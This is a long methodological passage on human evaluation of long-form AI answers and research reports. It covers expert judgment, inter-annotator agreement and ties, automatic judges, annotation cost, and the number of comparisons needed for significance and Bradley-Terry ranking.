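The average of 61.8% gives each field the same weight, so one lawyer's ten choices count as much as the 45 choices of three historians. If every judgment counts equally, the experts preferred GPT-3 in 78 of 145 cases, or 54%. The historians preferred it in only 11 of 45 cases, while the other experts preferred it in 67 of 100. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the share of judgments that come from history, and "experts slightly prefer GPT-3" doesn't describe either the historians or the other experts very well.

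Historians had better human answers to choose from, though they may also be stricter judges. The history questions evidently came from a separate forum, AskHistorians, and were the longest and most complex in the study. The human answers to them that were compared with GPT-3's averaged 356 words, about four times the length of GPT-3's. Xu and colleagues think this is the likely reason for GPT-3's poor results in history. Length probably mattered in other fields too, since always picking the longer answer would have matched 68% of the experts' choices overall.

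In law, one lawyer compared ten pairs of answers and chose GPT-3's in nine. That lawyer may have had excellent reasons, but a second could easily have produced a different figure.

### What experts and contractors gave as reasons

Xu and colleagues read 50 explanations from experts and 50 from WebGPT's contractors, all comparing a human answer with a machine answer. Completeness decided the experts' choices twice as often as the contractors'. The experts also mentioned factual accuracy more often, in 36 explanations compared with 20.

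The two groups also meant different things by accuracy. One contractor compared an answer with its references, as the instructions required, and objected that it called pi bonds, a type of chemical bond, the weakest of all, when the references described them only as weaker than another type. An expert objected to an answer about nutrition, saying that humans are not more complex than other animals, which requires some knowledge of biology to judge.

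Specific detail can impress a reader who can't check it. A contractor compared two answers about why the solar system is flat. The human-written answer gave the standard explanation, conservation of angular momentum, in a few sentences, and the contractor found it too brief and simplistic. The contractor preferred the machine's answer, calling it useful, interesting and detailed. One of its details was that Pluto's orbit is tilted because of Pluto's low gravity and isolation, but astronomers generally attribute the tilt to Neptune's influence.

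These examples are more persuasive than the counts, because the groups judged different questions and wrote under different conditions. The experts had a form with instructions to look for factual errors, unanswered parts of the question, false assumptions, irrelevant material and unclear writing, and to quote examples. The contractors' comments were optional. Experts wrote 174 words on average and contractors 46. People who write almost four times as much, and are reminded to look for factual errors, will mention accuracy more often regardless of their expertise. The completeness figures include only deciding factors, so comment length should matter less, but a difference of 12 to 6 in samples of 50 could be chance.

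Nobody checked the experts' judgments either, and they seem to have missed at least one mistake. A biology question asked how the body makes sperm with an X or a Y chromosome. One human-written answer said that both men and women have an XY pair, although women normally have two X chromosomes. Two biology experts preferred this answer, one for its clearer example and the other for its flow and fuller coverage. The second also criticised the rival answer for not distinguishing between men and women. Neither mentions the error in the excerpts that Xu and colleagues print. It was probably a typo that a biologist might correct without noticing, but a beginner might believe it.

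Experts are probably better at catching factual mistakes, as the blood thinner case suggests. To measure how much better, a study would need to have experts and contractors judge the same pairs of answers with the same form, preferably with some known errors planted in the answers.

### Experts judging their own questions

Because a computer science degree doesn't make someone an authority on every research topic in the field, Hwang and colleagues tested depth of expertise within it. They recruited five people through Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science, and the fifth was a mathematician who had annotated computer science before.

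For the 60 pairs in the "near-expert" round, the four computer scientists chose existing questions within or near their expertise. For the "deep-expert" round, all five experts wrote five questions each on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports written in reply. In both rounds, the experts rated the individual qualities of the reports before ranking them.

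The automatic judge agreed with the two groups as follows. The first row compares its overall score with the experts' preferences, and the others compare its score for one quality with the experts' ratings of that quality:

| Judgment | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |
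| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |

Overall agreement fell with deeper expertise, although Hwang and colleagues had thought it reasonable to expect less noise and higher agreement. They conclude that a language model can substitute for a researcher from a nearby area but not yet for a specialist.

The evidence for this is thin. The overall agreement figures are 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, a difference that could easily be chance, and agreement on relevance moved in the opposite direction. The later round also used new questions, included the mathematician, and replaced Elicit, which the researchers could no longer access, with a system called Falcon. Elicit's reports had caused much of the disagreement in the main round, so one might have expected agreement to rise without them.

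In a follow-up on relevance, Hwang and colleagues chose the ten questions from each round on which the experts and the judge had disagreed most overall. They showed the experts 151 passages where the two differed on relevance, with the judge's reasoning when available. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Both groups kept their own answer only about 15% to 17% of the time.

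One interpretation is that deep experts know the literature well enough to tell when a citation supports only part of a claim, and are less likely to be swayed by a machine's confident explanation. The drop in agreement on citation recall fits this interpretation. So does the fact-checking experiment with crowdworkers, in which people who knew little about a claim often followed ChatGPT's explanation when it was wrong. Some of the near-experts' switches may have been the same kind of mistake.

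Deep experts may instead hold narrower standards. Someone who writes a question about their own research probably has a particular answer in mind, and may mark down a report that would satisfy most people who asked it. In the follow-up, deep experts insisted on their own answers about as often as near-experts did, and attributed more of the differences to taste. This slightly favours the narrower-standards explanation, because deep experts should have insisted more often if they had been noticing real errors in the judge's reasoning.

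Both could be true, and the design can't separate them, because only one person judged the reports on each deep-expert question. If a second specialist in the same topic agreed with the first and not with the machine, the two would probably be seeing something the machine did not detect. In the OpenScholar study, by contrast, nobody judged a reply to their own question. This avoids the problem, but the judge may be less sure what the asker wanted.

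### Matching annotators to the purpose

Two physics experts in Xu and colleagues' study disagreed about an answer explaining how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once. The answer compared sound to ocean waves meeting and combining into a new pattern. One expert rejected it because ocean waves are transverse, moving up and down, while sound waves are longitudinal, moving back and forth. The other preferred it because the comparison made the idea easy to understand.

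The first expert was judging as a physicist, although the objection hardly matters to the explanation because both kinds of wave combine in the same way. The second was trying to judge as a beginner would, and other experts did this too. An economist, for example, praised an answer about inflation as easy to follow for someone without a background in economics. The economist was guessing, and someone without that background could have reported whether they followed it.

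The best judge of usefulness is the kind of person who will read the answer. For questions from Explain Like I'm Five, that is a curious person who doesn't know the subject, and a crowdworker may be closer to this than a specialist. Judging correctness requires a specialist, because the intended reader is asking about something they don't know. Hwang and colleagues similarly recommend checking automatic judges with deep experts when a measure depends on detailed knowledge, and with near-experts when the judge is meant to imitate general users. Sometimes one person can judge both usefulness and correctness, as when a researcher asks for a report on their own topic.

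Hiring a specialist for every subject is difficult, and a cheaper option is to let annotators skip questions they don't understand. GopherCite's raters could do this, and Menick and colleagues reported results only for the 115 of 307 short factual questions on which every system had a rated answer. If raters skip the hardest questions, every system will look better on those that remain. Hwang and colleagues gave 15 researchers a skip button when checking citations, but asked them to avoid it where possible so that the sample would not consist mainly of simple claims.

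An evaluator can also have specialists check each answer for serious errors, then have intended readers choose between the answers that passed. The specialists need to read each answer only once, so with ten systems they would check ten answers per question instead of comparing 45 pairs.

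## Measuring agreement and deciding what disagreement means

Even annotators with the same background sometimes prefer different answers. Evaluators therefore often have two or more annotators judge the same pairs and report how often they agree, which is known as inter-annotator agreement. This is an imperfect measure of annotation quality, because annotators can agree by making the same mistake, and careful annotators can disagree when two answers are equally good or when they want different things from an answer.

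### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same judgment. Some of this would happen by luck, since two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

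In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, choose the better of two research reports in 5,651 pairs. Three experts judged each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and chance agreement was 50%, so kappa was (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428. All three chose the same report in 57.8% of the pairs and split two to one in the rest.

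Letting annotators call a tie lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa. In a pilot for *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that write illustrated research reports, two raters chose between A, B and a tie. They agreed on 13 of 20 pairs (65%), a lower rate than in the larger study, but their kappa was higher, at 0.466.

Kappa also depends on how the evaluator labels the options. Suppose two annotators each prefer the human answer to the model's in 90% of pairs, whatever the answers contain. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the evaluator records their choices as "human" or "model", chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. If the evaluator puts the answers in random order and records "left" or "right", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. The first kappa measures whether the annotators agree beyond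 their shared preference for human answers, while the second measures whether they pick the same text. Both are reasonable to measure, but readers need to know which one a study reports.

The labels used to describe kappa values are not much help, because papers apply different ones to nearly the same value. Lv and colleagues, following a scale from 1977, describe 0.428 as moderate. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes 0.42 as good.

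### Figures from different studies

These are the main figures for overall preferences between long answers or reports, with the conditions that affect them:

| Study | Annotators and material | Ties | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | Trained contractors, answers with references | Allowed, with half credit for a tie against a choice | 73% | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Experts judging answers in their own field | Not allowed | 80% | 0.40 (economics) to 0.65 (history) |
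| Rosset and colleagues | Contractors, model answers to difficult research questions | Not allowed | – | 0.42 |
| Fan, Ling and colleagues | Annotators with a background in the subject and a reference answer | Allowed | – | About 0.65 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Experts, computer science reports | Allowed, with no credit for a tie against a choice | 55.0% | – |
| Lv and colleagues | Experts, two strong reports per question | Not allowed | 71.4% | 0.428 |

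Some of these figures come from very few pairs. Economics and physics each had two experts judging 20 pairs. If chance agreement was about 50%, the kappa of 0.40 in economics means the experts agreed on 14 pairs, and the kappa of 0.50 in physics means they agreed on 15, so the fields differ by only one pair.

Annotation conditions also raise some agreement figures. In the LFQA-E study, for example, Fan, Ling and colleagues gave the annotators a shared answer key and required them to reach 90% consistency on 35 practice records before starting. The annotators' kappa of 0.65 therefore doesn't show that they were better judges than the economists.

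### What to do with ties

When one annotator chooses answer A and the other calls a tie, they have neither agreed nor contradicted each other. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs. They give the same verdict on 55, choose opposite answers on 15, and on the other 30 only one of them calls a tie. Their agreement could be any of these:

- 55%, if a tie against a choice counts as disagreement
- 70%, if it earns half credit
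- 79%, if the evaluator leaves those 30 pairs out (55 / 70)

Nakano and colleagues gave half credit, while Hwang and colleagues gave none. The gap between WebGPT's 73% agreement and the 55.0% for research reports is therefore weak evidence of which annotators were more consistent.

Hwang and colleagues add in a footnote that their own agreement figure rises from 55.0% to 82.9% if pairs where one expert called a tie and the other picked an answer earn half credit. Half credit can't produce that increase. The experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, so even if every disagreement had involved a tie, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. They may have given full credit instead, in which case the experts chose opposite answers on about 17% of pairs, and half credit would have produced about 69%. Whatever the exact figure, a large part of the disagreement came from one expert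 seeing a difference where the other saw none.

Annotators also vary in how readily they call a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. People who called more ties agreed less with the group, and the study suggests that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. That may be true, but a tie is useful information when an annotator sees no difference, and forcing a choice would make them guess.

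Ties also complicate comparisons between people and automatic judges. Language models rarely call ties. On pairs that people in the LFQA-E study labelled as ties, the best model also called a tie only 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese. The judge that Hwang and colleagues tested gives numerical scores, which are almost never exactly equal, so the team counted two scores as tied if they differed by less than a threshold. They set the threshold so that the judge produced about as many ties as the experts.

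The simplest remedy is to publish how often two annotators gave the same verdict, how often only one of them called a tie, and how often they chose opposite answers. Readers can then apply any rule for counting ties. Without such records, even the original researchers may be unable to explain how they calculated an agreement figure. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* reports 69.8% agreement between annotators in its main study, but states that the individual votes no longer exist and that nobody can reconstruct how the study handled ties.

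### Why similar systems lower agreement

Agreement also depends on which systems an evaluator includes. People readily agree that a good report is better than a bad one, but two good reports give them less to agree about. Hwang and colleagues tested this by recalculating agreement for different subsets of their six systems:

| Systems included | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| The two ranked highest | 55.3% |
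| The three ranked highest | 57.0% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| One high, one middle and one low | 64.1% |
| One high and one low | 73.1% |

The experts, instructions and rule for ties stayed the same, but choosing different systems changed agreement by 18 points, as much as the gap between this study and WebGPT.

Rosset and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4's choices with a human majority's. People preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's in 94% of pairs, and on those pairs GPT-4 as a judge matched the majority 92.7% of the time. For two more elaborate systems, which people preferred about equally often, it matched the majority only 58.9% of the time.

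An evaluator could therefore raise agreement by adding a much weaker system to the comparison. Lv and colleagues instead discarded reports with obvious faults and kept the two best for each question, because easy choices would have taught their model little. Their 71.4% agreement may reflect more careful judgment than a higher figure from a study with an obvious loser. As systems improve and become more alike, agreement should fall even if annotators work just as carefully.

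### How accurate 73% agreement would make an annotator

It is tempting to treat agreement as a measure of accuracy. With two strong assumptions, it can be. Suppose that one answer in every pair is truly better, and that each annotator picks it with the same probability, *a*, independently of the other. The two agree when both are right, which has probability *a*², or both wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)². For WebGPT's 73%, ignoring the complication of half credit for ties:

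*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.73

This gives *a* ≈ 0.84, so each contractor would pick the better answer about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three such contractors would be right about 93% of the time. The equation has a second solution, 0.16, because contractors who were wrong 84% of the time would agree just as often. Agreement alone can't rule this out, but it is usually reasonable to assume that contractors are right more often than they are wrong.

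The first assumption fails if some pairs have no better answer. Suppose 46% of pairs have an obvious winner that everyone picks, and the answers in the other 54% are equally good, so each annotator effectively picks at random. Two annotators would agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 46% + 27%, or 73% again. But a majority vote would not improve the labels, because everyone already agrees on the first group and the second has no right answer.

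These two situations call for different responses, but an evaluator needs at least four judgments on the same pair of answers to tell them apart. When three people choose between two answers, the rate of pairwise agreement determines how often all three agree, so both situations would produce the same expected number of split votes.

The second assumption fails if annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose a persuasive error misleads every annotator in 20% of pairs. They then agree on all of those pairs, and need to agree on only about 66% of the rest to reach 73% overall. By the same equation, each annotator would be right in about 63% of all pairs, not 84%. Adding annotators would help only with the other 80% of pairs.

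Shared mistakes are a real risk with long answers, because people without specialist knowledge all tend to trust confident, fluent writing. Experts can make them too, as when the two biologists preferred the answer with the wrong chromosomes. The 84% is best treated as what 73% agreement would imply under favourable conditions.

### Noise or a difference in values

The disagreement that remains may be noise, caused by tiredness, a misread sentence or a choice too close to call. If so, it is sensible to collect several judgments and take the majority. Or annotators may want different things from an answer, so that each is right by their own standards. A majority vote then records the most common preference and discards the others.

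Most datasets are built on the first interpretation. Lv and colleagues record only which report the majority preferred, so a two-to-one split looks the same as a unanimous choice. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), another test of research reports, had three experts score the reports for each of 50 tasks, and went further in one part of its analysis by leaving out 13 tasks on which their scores were inconsistent with one another. This removes unreliable scores if the experts were careless, but if they had different priorities, it removes the tasks on which those differences mattered most.

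Some disagreement is probably noise, because people also disagree with themselves. When participants in the study of personalised responses repeated 75 comparisons, they chose the same side in 51, or 68%. This is no higher than the agreement between different people in several of the studies above. The responses were different from research reports, but the result shows that a person's choice can change even when their values don't.

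Xu and colleagues favour the second interpretation. They insist that disagreement between their experts did not mean one of them had judged badly, and they describe asking for "overall answer quality" as futile. The disagreement between two physicists about ocean waves supports their view, since nothing suggests that either would have changed their mind on a second reading.

Hwang and colleagues similarly conclude that inconsistent preferences often reflect distinct ideas of quality and not random noise. Their experts rated each report's relevance, coverage and citations, as well as how informative and well organised it was, how much background it gave, and how well it flowed. The experts differed in how much weight they gave these qualities.

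This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Each expert rated reports for only five or ten questions in these rounds, so a few unusual reports could change which quality seemed to matter most to them. The experts also judged different questions, and an expert whose questions produced reports with poor citations would seem to care more about citations. A stronger test would have all the experts rate the same reports, then check whether each expert prioritized the same qualities on a second set.

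Differences in agreement across topics can also be interpreted in more than one way. In Lv and colleagues' data, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. They attribute this to law being easier to verify and the arts being more subjective. But the reports on the arts may also have been closer in quality, which would lower agreement even among people with identical tastes.

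The two interpretations have different consequences for a majority vote. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a short answer and 40% a full one. With three annotators, the short answer wins about 65% of the time. With 101, it wins about 98% of the time. The label is now much more stable, but 40% of readers still want the full answer, and a system trained on the label will learn to give them the short one. Publishing the individual votes would preserve this information at no extra cost. It would also help to have some annotators judge the same pairs again a few weeks later. If they repeat their own choices but still differ from one another, the disagreement is probably about values.

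### Agreement as a ceiling for automatic judges

Disagreement between people also limits how well they can test an automatic judge. If two experts choose different answers, no judge can match both, so researchers often treat human agreement as a practical ceiling on a judge's agreement with people. Hwang and colleagues, for instance, report 51.6% agreement between their judge and the experts and 55.0% among the experts, and conclude that the judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

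A judge can match a majority vote more often than one annotator matches another, because voting removes some of the individual noise. On *DeepResearch Bench*, the automatic judge matched the experts' average preference in 71.3% of pairs, while individual experts matched each other in 68.4%. The higher figure doesn't make it a better judge than an expert, because the experts were compared with other individuals rather than with the average, which is easier to match.

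The effect was larger in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of persuasive arguments. People agreed with each other on only 56.0% of pairs, barely above chance, but a language model matched their majority on 72.0%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same effect when people and models sorted texts into categories. Individual models generally agreed more with the majority of three people than with each person individually. A majority vote of models also agreed more with individual people than the average single model did, so the improvement came from voting and not from any special ability of the models.

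This matters for a claim by Lv and colleagues, whose system writes a list of criteria for each question and scores both reports against it. The system matched the experts' majority choice in 65.7% of test pairs. They call the 71.4% agreement between individual experts a practical upper bound, and infer that most of the system's remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But the system was scored against the majority of three experts, not against individual experts. If one report in every pair were better and the experts made independent mistakes at the same rate, each expert would be right about 83% of the time, and a perfect judge would match the majority in about 92% of pairs. The upper bound would be as low as 71.4% only if every pair were either obvious or a coin toss. The real limit is probably between these two figures, so the system may have much more room to improve than they suggest.

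A fairer comparison measures the person and the model against the same people. *STATe-of-Thoughts* did this by removing one person from the group and checking whether that person or the model agreed more with the others. The model agreed with them at least as much as the person did in 84.1% of these comparisons. This is better evidence than the 72.0% figure that the model could replace one member of the group, but it still measures only how typical the model's choices were.

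Evaluators can also measure the judge's agreement on only the pairs where people agreed with each other. When Hwang and colleagues did this, the judge's agreement with the experts rose from 51.6% to 62.4%, so some of the original disagreement evidently came from pairs that also divided the experts. But the judge still differed from the experts on more than a third of the pairs where both had given the same verdict, which disagreement between the experts can't explain.

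Reaching the ceiling also doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, because a judge that misses an error all the annotators missed will score higher than one that catches it. To tell these judges apart, an evaluator needs some pairs in which the better answer is known independently, for example because an error was planted in the other answer.

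## Counting the cost: time, pay and the number of judgments needed

Planted errors, repeat judgments and second opinions all take up annotators' time. Comparing two long answers once can take from two minutes to half an hour, and an evaluator may need hundreds of comparisons to show that one system is slightly better than another.

### Time and pay

These are the reported times, with what the annotators earned:

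| Study | What the annotator did | Time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | Compared two answers | About 2 minutes | Unpaid |
| Fan, Ling and colleagues | Compared two answers using a reference answer | About 7 minutes | $2.90 to $4.30 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Compared two answers with their references | About 10 minutes | An hourly wage |
| Xu and colleagues | Compared two answers and explained the choice in writing | 15 to 30 minutes | $6.50 to $13 |
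| Hwang and colleagues | Ranked three research reports | 45 to 50 minutes | $31 on average |
| Hwang and colleagues | Rated each report's qualities, then ranked all three | 90 minutes | $31 on average |

Two of these studies paid by the task, so their hourly rates are the payment divided by the time. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 for each comparison. Fan, Ling and colleagues paid $2 for a question with four to six comparisons, which would take 28 to 42 minutes. Paying by the task also gives people a reason to hurry, probably a strong one at these rates.

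Comparing long-form answers is slow partly because of their length. Krishna and colleagues also paid crowdworkers 4 cents per pair to judge whether two short questions meant the same thing, which they estimated at $8 to $12 an hour, or 12 to 18 seconds per pair. Their volunteers took seven to ten times as long to compare a pair of answers.

Checking citations adds to the judges' work. At the TREC 2024 contest for systems that search and then write, entrants could cite up to 20 passages for every sentence, and a passage typically ran to 500 to 1,000 characters. A ten-sentence answer could therefore come with about 25,000 words of evidence. According to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), the organisers did not have the resources to check it all, so they had judges read only the first passage cited for each sentence and covered more topics instead. A sentence would therefore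 have looked unsupported if its support was only in a later citation.

The effect of expertise is harder to isolate. Xu and colleagues' experts were slow partly because they also wrote long explanations, while the experts in the OpenScholar study took about five minutes per judgment. Expertise mainly raises the hourly rate. The clearest evidence of how the task affects time comes from Hwang and colleagues, whose experts took nearly twice as long when they also rated relevance, coverage and citations.

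The totals for whole projects vary widely:

- Xu and colleagues paid $845 for 260 judgments, which took somewhere between 65 and 130 hours.
- Hwang and colleagues' experts produced 400 rankings in the main round, which took about 320 hours and cost about $10,000, or $16 for each of the 600 pairs.
- Fan, Ling and colleagues collected two judgments on each of 7,323 pairs, which at seven minutes each comes to about 1,700 hours.
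- WebGPT's 21,548 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. At $31 an hour they would have cost about $110,000.

None of these figures includes recruiting, training or checking the annotators. Hwang and colleagues paid $31 an hour in their 2026 study, mostly to people with doctorates, which is also modest for specialist work. If a practising doctor or lawyer charged $150 an hour, the same 320 hours would cost $48,000.

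Cost also affects which systems researchers study. Fan, Ling and colleagues used answers from GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. They avoided stronger models such as GPT-4o because annotators would have found the answers harder to tell apart, which would have raised the cost. This was sensible with a limited budget, but their dataset therefore tests automatic judges on weaker answers than people now get from the leading systems.

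Krishna and colleagues concluded that researchers need simpler tasks, and pointed to a design that reveals a text one sentence at a time and counts how many sentences pass as human. This design is quicker, but it measures whether a text seems human, not whether it answers the question. Nakano and colleagues thought simpler tasks were worth pursuing but didn't see an easy way to break their own task into much smaller parts.

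### How many comparisons it takes to show a difference

Suppose annotators would prefer system A to system B in 55% of all possible comparisons. In a sample of 50, B could easily come out ahead by luck. Evaluators usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a winner when the systems are equal. They also want enough power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, and typically aim for 80%.

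Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard formula for the number of comparisons. With a 5% risk in a two-sided test and 80% power, it becomes:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / 4δ²

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. For a win rate of 55%, δ is 0.05 and n is 7.84 / 0.01, or about 780. Rounded results for other win rates are:

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
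|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 195 | 260 |
| 70% | 50 | 65 |

Because the formula squares δ, halving the difference quadruples the number of comparisons needed. At ten minutes per comparison, as in WebGPT, 780 comparisons take 130 hours and 4,900 take more than 800.

When Krishna and colleagues compared relevant with random passages, the answers from relevant passages won 78 to 64, a win rate of 55% in 142 comparisons, excluding ties. A test of that size would detect a true win rate of 55% only about 22% of the time. With the freer version of the system, the answers from random passages won 63 to 52. Pooling the two versions gives 130 wins for relevant passages and 127 for random ones, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 57% for the relevant passages' win rate. The volunteers' judgments therefore rule out a large benefit from the documents but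 not a modest one. As further evidence that the documents had little effect, Krishna and colleagues found that the answers shared about as many words with the retrieved passages whether or not the system had seen them.

Lee argues that evaluators often mistake this kind of result for evidence that two systems are equal. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models, Lee found 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, not counting ties. In six pairs, the win rate was within 10 percentage points of 50%, and the typical one of these would need about 500 votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Six pairs are too few to tell how common such close comparisons are, but a developer comparing a model with a slightly revised version of itself is likely to face one.

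Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons to estimate the difference before deciding how many to buy. In one worked example, a model wins 56% of a pilot of 50, which implies a full study of about 730 comparisons for 90% power. But the 95% confidence interval for that pilot result is roughly 42% to 70%, so the full study could need only 65 comparisons, or the other model could be better. A pilot can reveal a very large difference, but for anything smaller it seems safer to decide in advance what difference would matter and plan enough comparisons to detect it.

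The formula underestimates the number of comparisons needed, for several reasons. It leaves out ties, so if 27% of judgments are ties, as in the test with relevant and random passages, an evaluator needs about 1,070 comparisons to get 780 in which one answer is preferred.

Annotators also make mistakes, which raises the number of comparisons needed to measure how often a system's answers are truly better. If WebGPT's contractors picked the better answer 84% of the time, as their agreement rate would imply under favourable assumptions, a system whose answers were truly better in 55% of pairs would win only 53.4% of comparisons (0.55 × 0.84 + 0.45 × 0.16). Detecting that takes about 1,700 comparisons instead of 780. For a system that was better in 60% of pairs, the number rises from 195 to about 425. The original numbers still apply if an evaluator only wants to know how often annotators like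 these would choose the system's answers, since a measured preference of 55% already includes their mistakes.

The formula also treats every judgment as independent, but one person who dislikes long answers will repeat that dislike in every comparison. If each annotator gives *m* judgments and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the result is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Even if ρ is only 0.01, 780 comparisons split evenly among five people have a factor of 2.55, which makes them equivalent to about 300 independent judgments. If 78 people make ten each, they are equivalent to about 715. Lee found almost no such effect from repeated questions on Chatbot Arena, but repeated annotators are a greater concern in a project like WebGPT, where five contractors supplied half the data.

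### Ranking ten systems

Comparing *k* systems with one another involves *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so six systems make 15 pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. Testing all 45 pairs among ten systems with 780 comparisons each would take about 35,000 comparisons, or nearly 6,000 hours at WebGPT's pace.

The $10,000 study by Hwang and colleagues covered 600 pairs of reports from 15 pairs of systems, so each pair of systems was compared on only about 40 questions. With those 40 questions alone, a system would need a true win rate of about 72% over its rival for an 80% chance of a clear result.

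Evaluators can reduce the number of sets of comparisons by testing every system against the same opponent, such as the top-voted Reddit answer. Ten systems then need ten sets, instead of the 45 needed to test every pair. But each set has to be larger, because ranking two systems now means comparing two win rates, each with its own sampling error. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from a 50% one takes about 1,570 comparisons for each system.

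This also assumes that results against the common opponent carry over to direct comparisons between the systems. They may not. The two versions of the *Hurdles* system had the same win rate against human answers, but one won more often when they were compared with each other. The opponent also needs to be similar in strength to the systems.

The other common method is to fit a rating model to all the results together. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each system a single number for its strength. *Fortytwo* (2025), a study that uses it to combine answers from several AI models, states the rule as follows:

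P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose A has a strength of 4, B of 2 and C of 1. Then A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and A beats C four times in five. An evaluator could use the first two results to predict the third without comparing A with C. Ratings often appear as logarithms of these strengths, so that equal gaps mean equal odds. Nakano and colleagues used such a scale for the model that scored WebGPT's answers, where a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred and a two-point lead means 88%.

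The saving comes from indirect evidence. If A and B have both played C, those results say something about A against B, though only half as much as the same number of direct comparisons for each pair, because there are two sources of error. With ten closely matched systems, each pair has one direct route and eight indirect ones, which together are worth five times the direct route alone. Each pair then needs about 157 comparisons instead of 780. The approximate totals for telling a 55% win rate from 50% between any two of ten systems are:

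| Method | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|
| A separate test for each of the 45 pairs | 35,000 |
| Each system against a common opponent of similar strength | 15,700 |
| A Bradley-Terry model fitted to results from all 45 pairs | 7,000 |

Evaluators can also skip some pairs entirely. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports a test with 50 paintings, which make 1,225 possible pairs. Ratings from a random half of the pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with ratings from all of them. This is encouraging, but the judgments came from a single AI model instead of a group of people, and some of the correlation was guaranteed because the full set included that half.

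*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes choosing the pairs as results come in. A sorting procedure decides which two models to compare next, and people keep judging that pair until there is a clear winner. To place a tenth system among nine that are already in order, an evaluator can test it against the middle one, then against the middle of the remaining half, and so on, which takes at most four tests instead of nine. Two nearly equal systems could still take up a large share of the available judgments. The stopping rule also needs care, because someone who checks for a winner after every judgment will eventually find one by luck.

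### When one strength is not enough

All these savings depend on the systems having a consistent order. If annotators prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it has better sources, and C to A because it covers more, no set of strengths can reproduce their choices, but the model will still produce a ranking.

Differences between people cause a similar problem. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a single Bradley-Terry model treats these differences as noise around one shared ranking. Suppose 60% of people choose A nine times out of ten, while the other 40% choose B 99 times out of a hundred. A gets 54% of the votes. But on the model's logarithmic scale, the second group's preference is about twice as strong as the first group's, so B is ahead on average. An evaluator who collects one vote from each person sees only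 the 54%. Repeated judgments from the same people would reveal how strongly each group prefers its choice, but they can be hard to get. One Chatbot Arena dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

Annotators also differ in how careful they are. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a version of the model that estimates each rater's reliability along with each system's strength, and reports more consistent rankings. Two of its researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of analysis. A model that estimates reliability may also give less weight to raters who simply want something different from an answer.

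Bradley-Terry rankings also handle ties poorly. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that when a large share of comparisons were ties, the systems became hard to distinguish and a stable order took many more comparisons. Experts judging research reports often declare ties, so the method may help them less than the table suggests.

### Why a new model needs new judgments

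An answer key for short questions is paid for once and can then be used to mark any number of systems. A preference is a judgment about two particular answers, so a new model's answers need new judgments. Even changing the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are produces new answers. Nakano and colleagues used human comparisons to tune this setting for WebGPT, but only sparingly because the comparisons were noisy and expensive. They put less effort into tuning their smaller models.

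Old answers can still be compared with a new system's answers, and in a Bradley-Terry model the old results still provide estimates of the old systems' strengths. But even if those strengths were known exactly, placing one new system to within the same 5 points would take about 780 new comparisons. A team that released a new version every week would need 130 hours of judging a week at WebGPT's pace. The new annotators would also have to judge similar questions by the same standards as the old ones, or the two sets of results couldn't be combined.

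A reference answer like those in LFQA-E can also be reused, but someone still has to read each new answer and compare it with the reference.

Comparisons collected for evaluation can be reused as training data. Nakano and colleagues had collected many of theirs to evaluate earlier versions of WebGPT, and did not want to waste them. They used about 16,000 comparisons to train a model that predicts preferences and kept 5,500 to test it.

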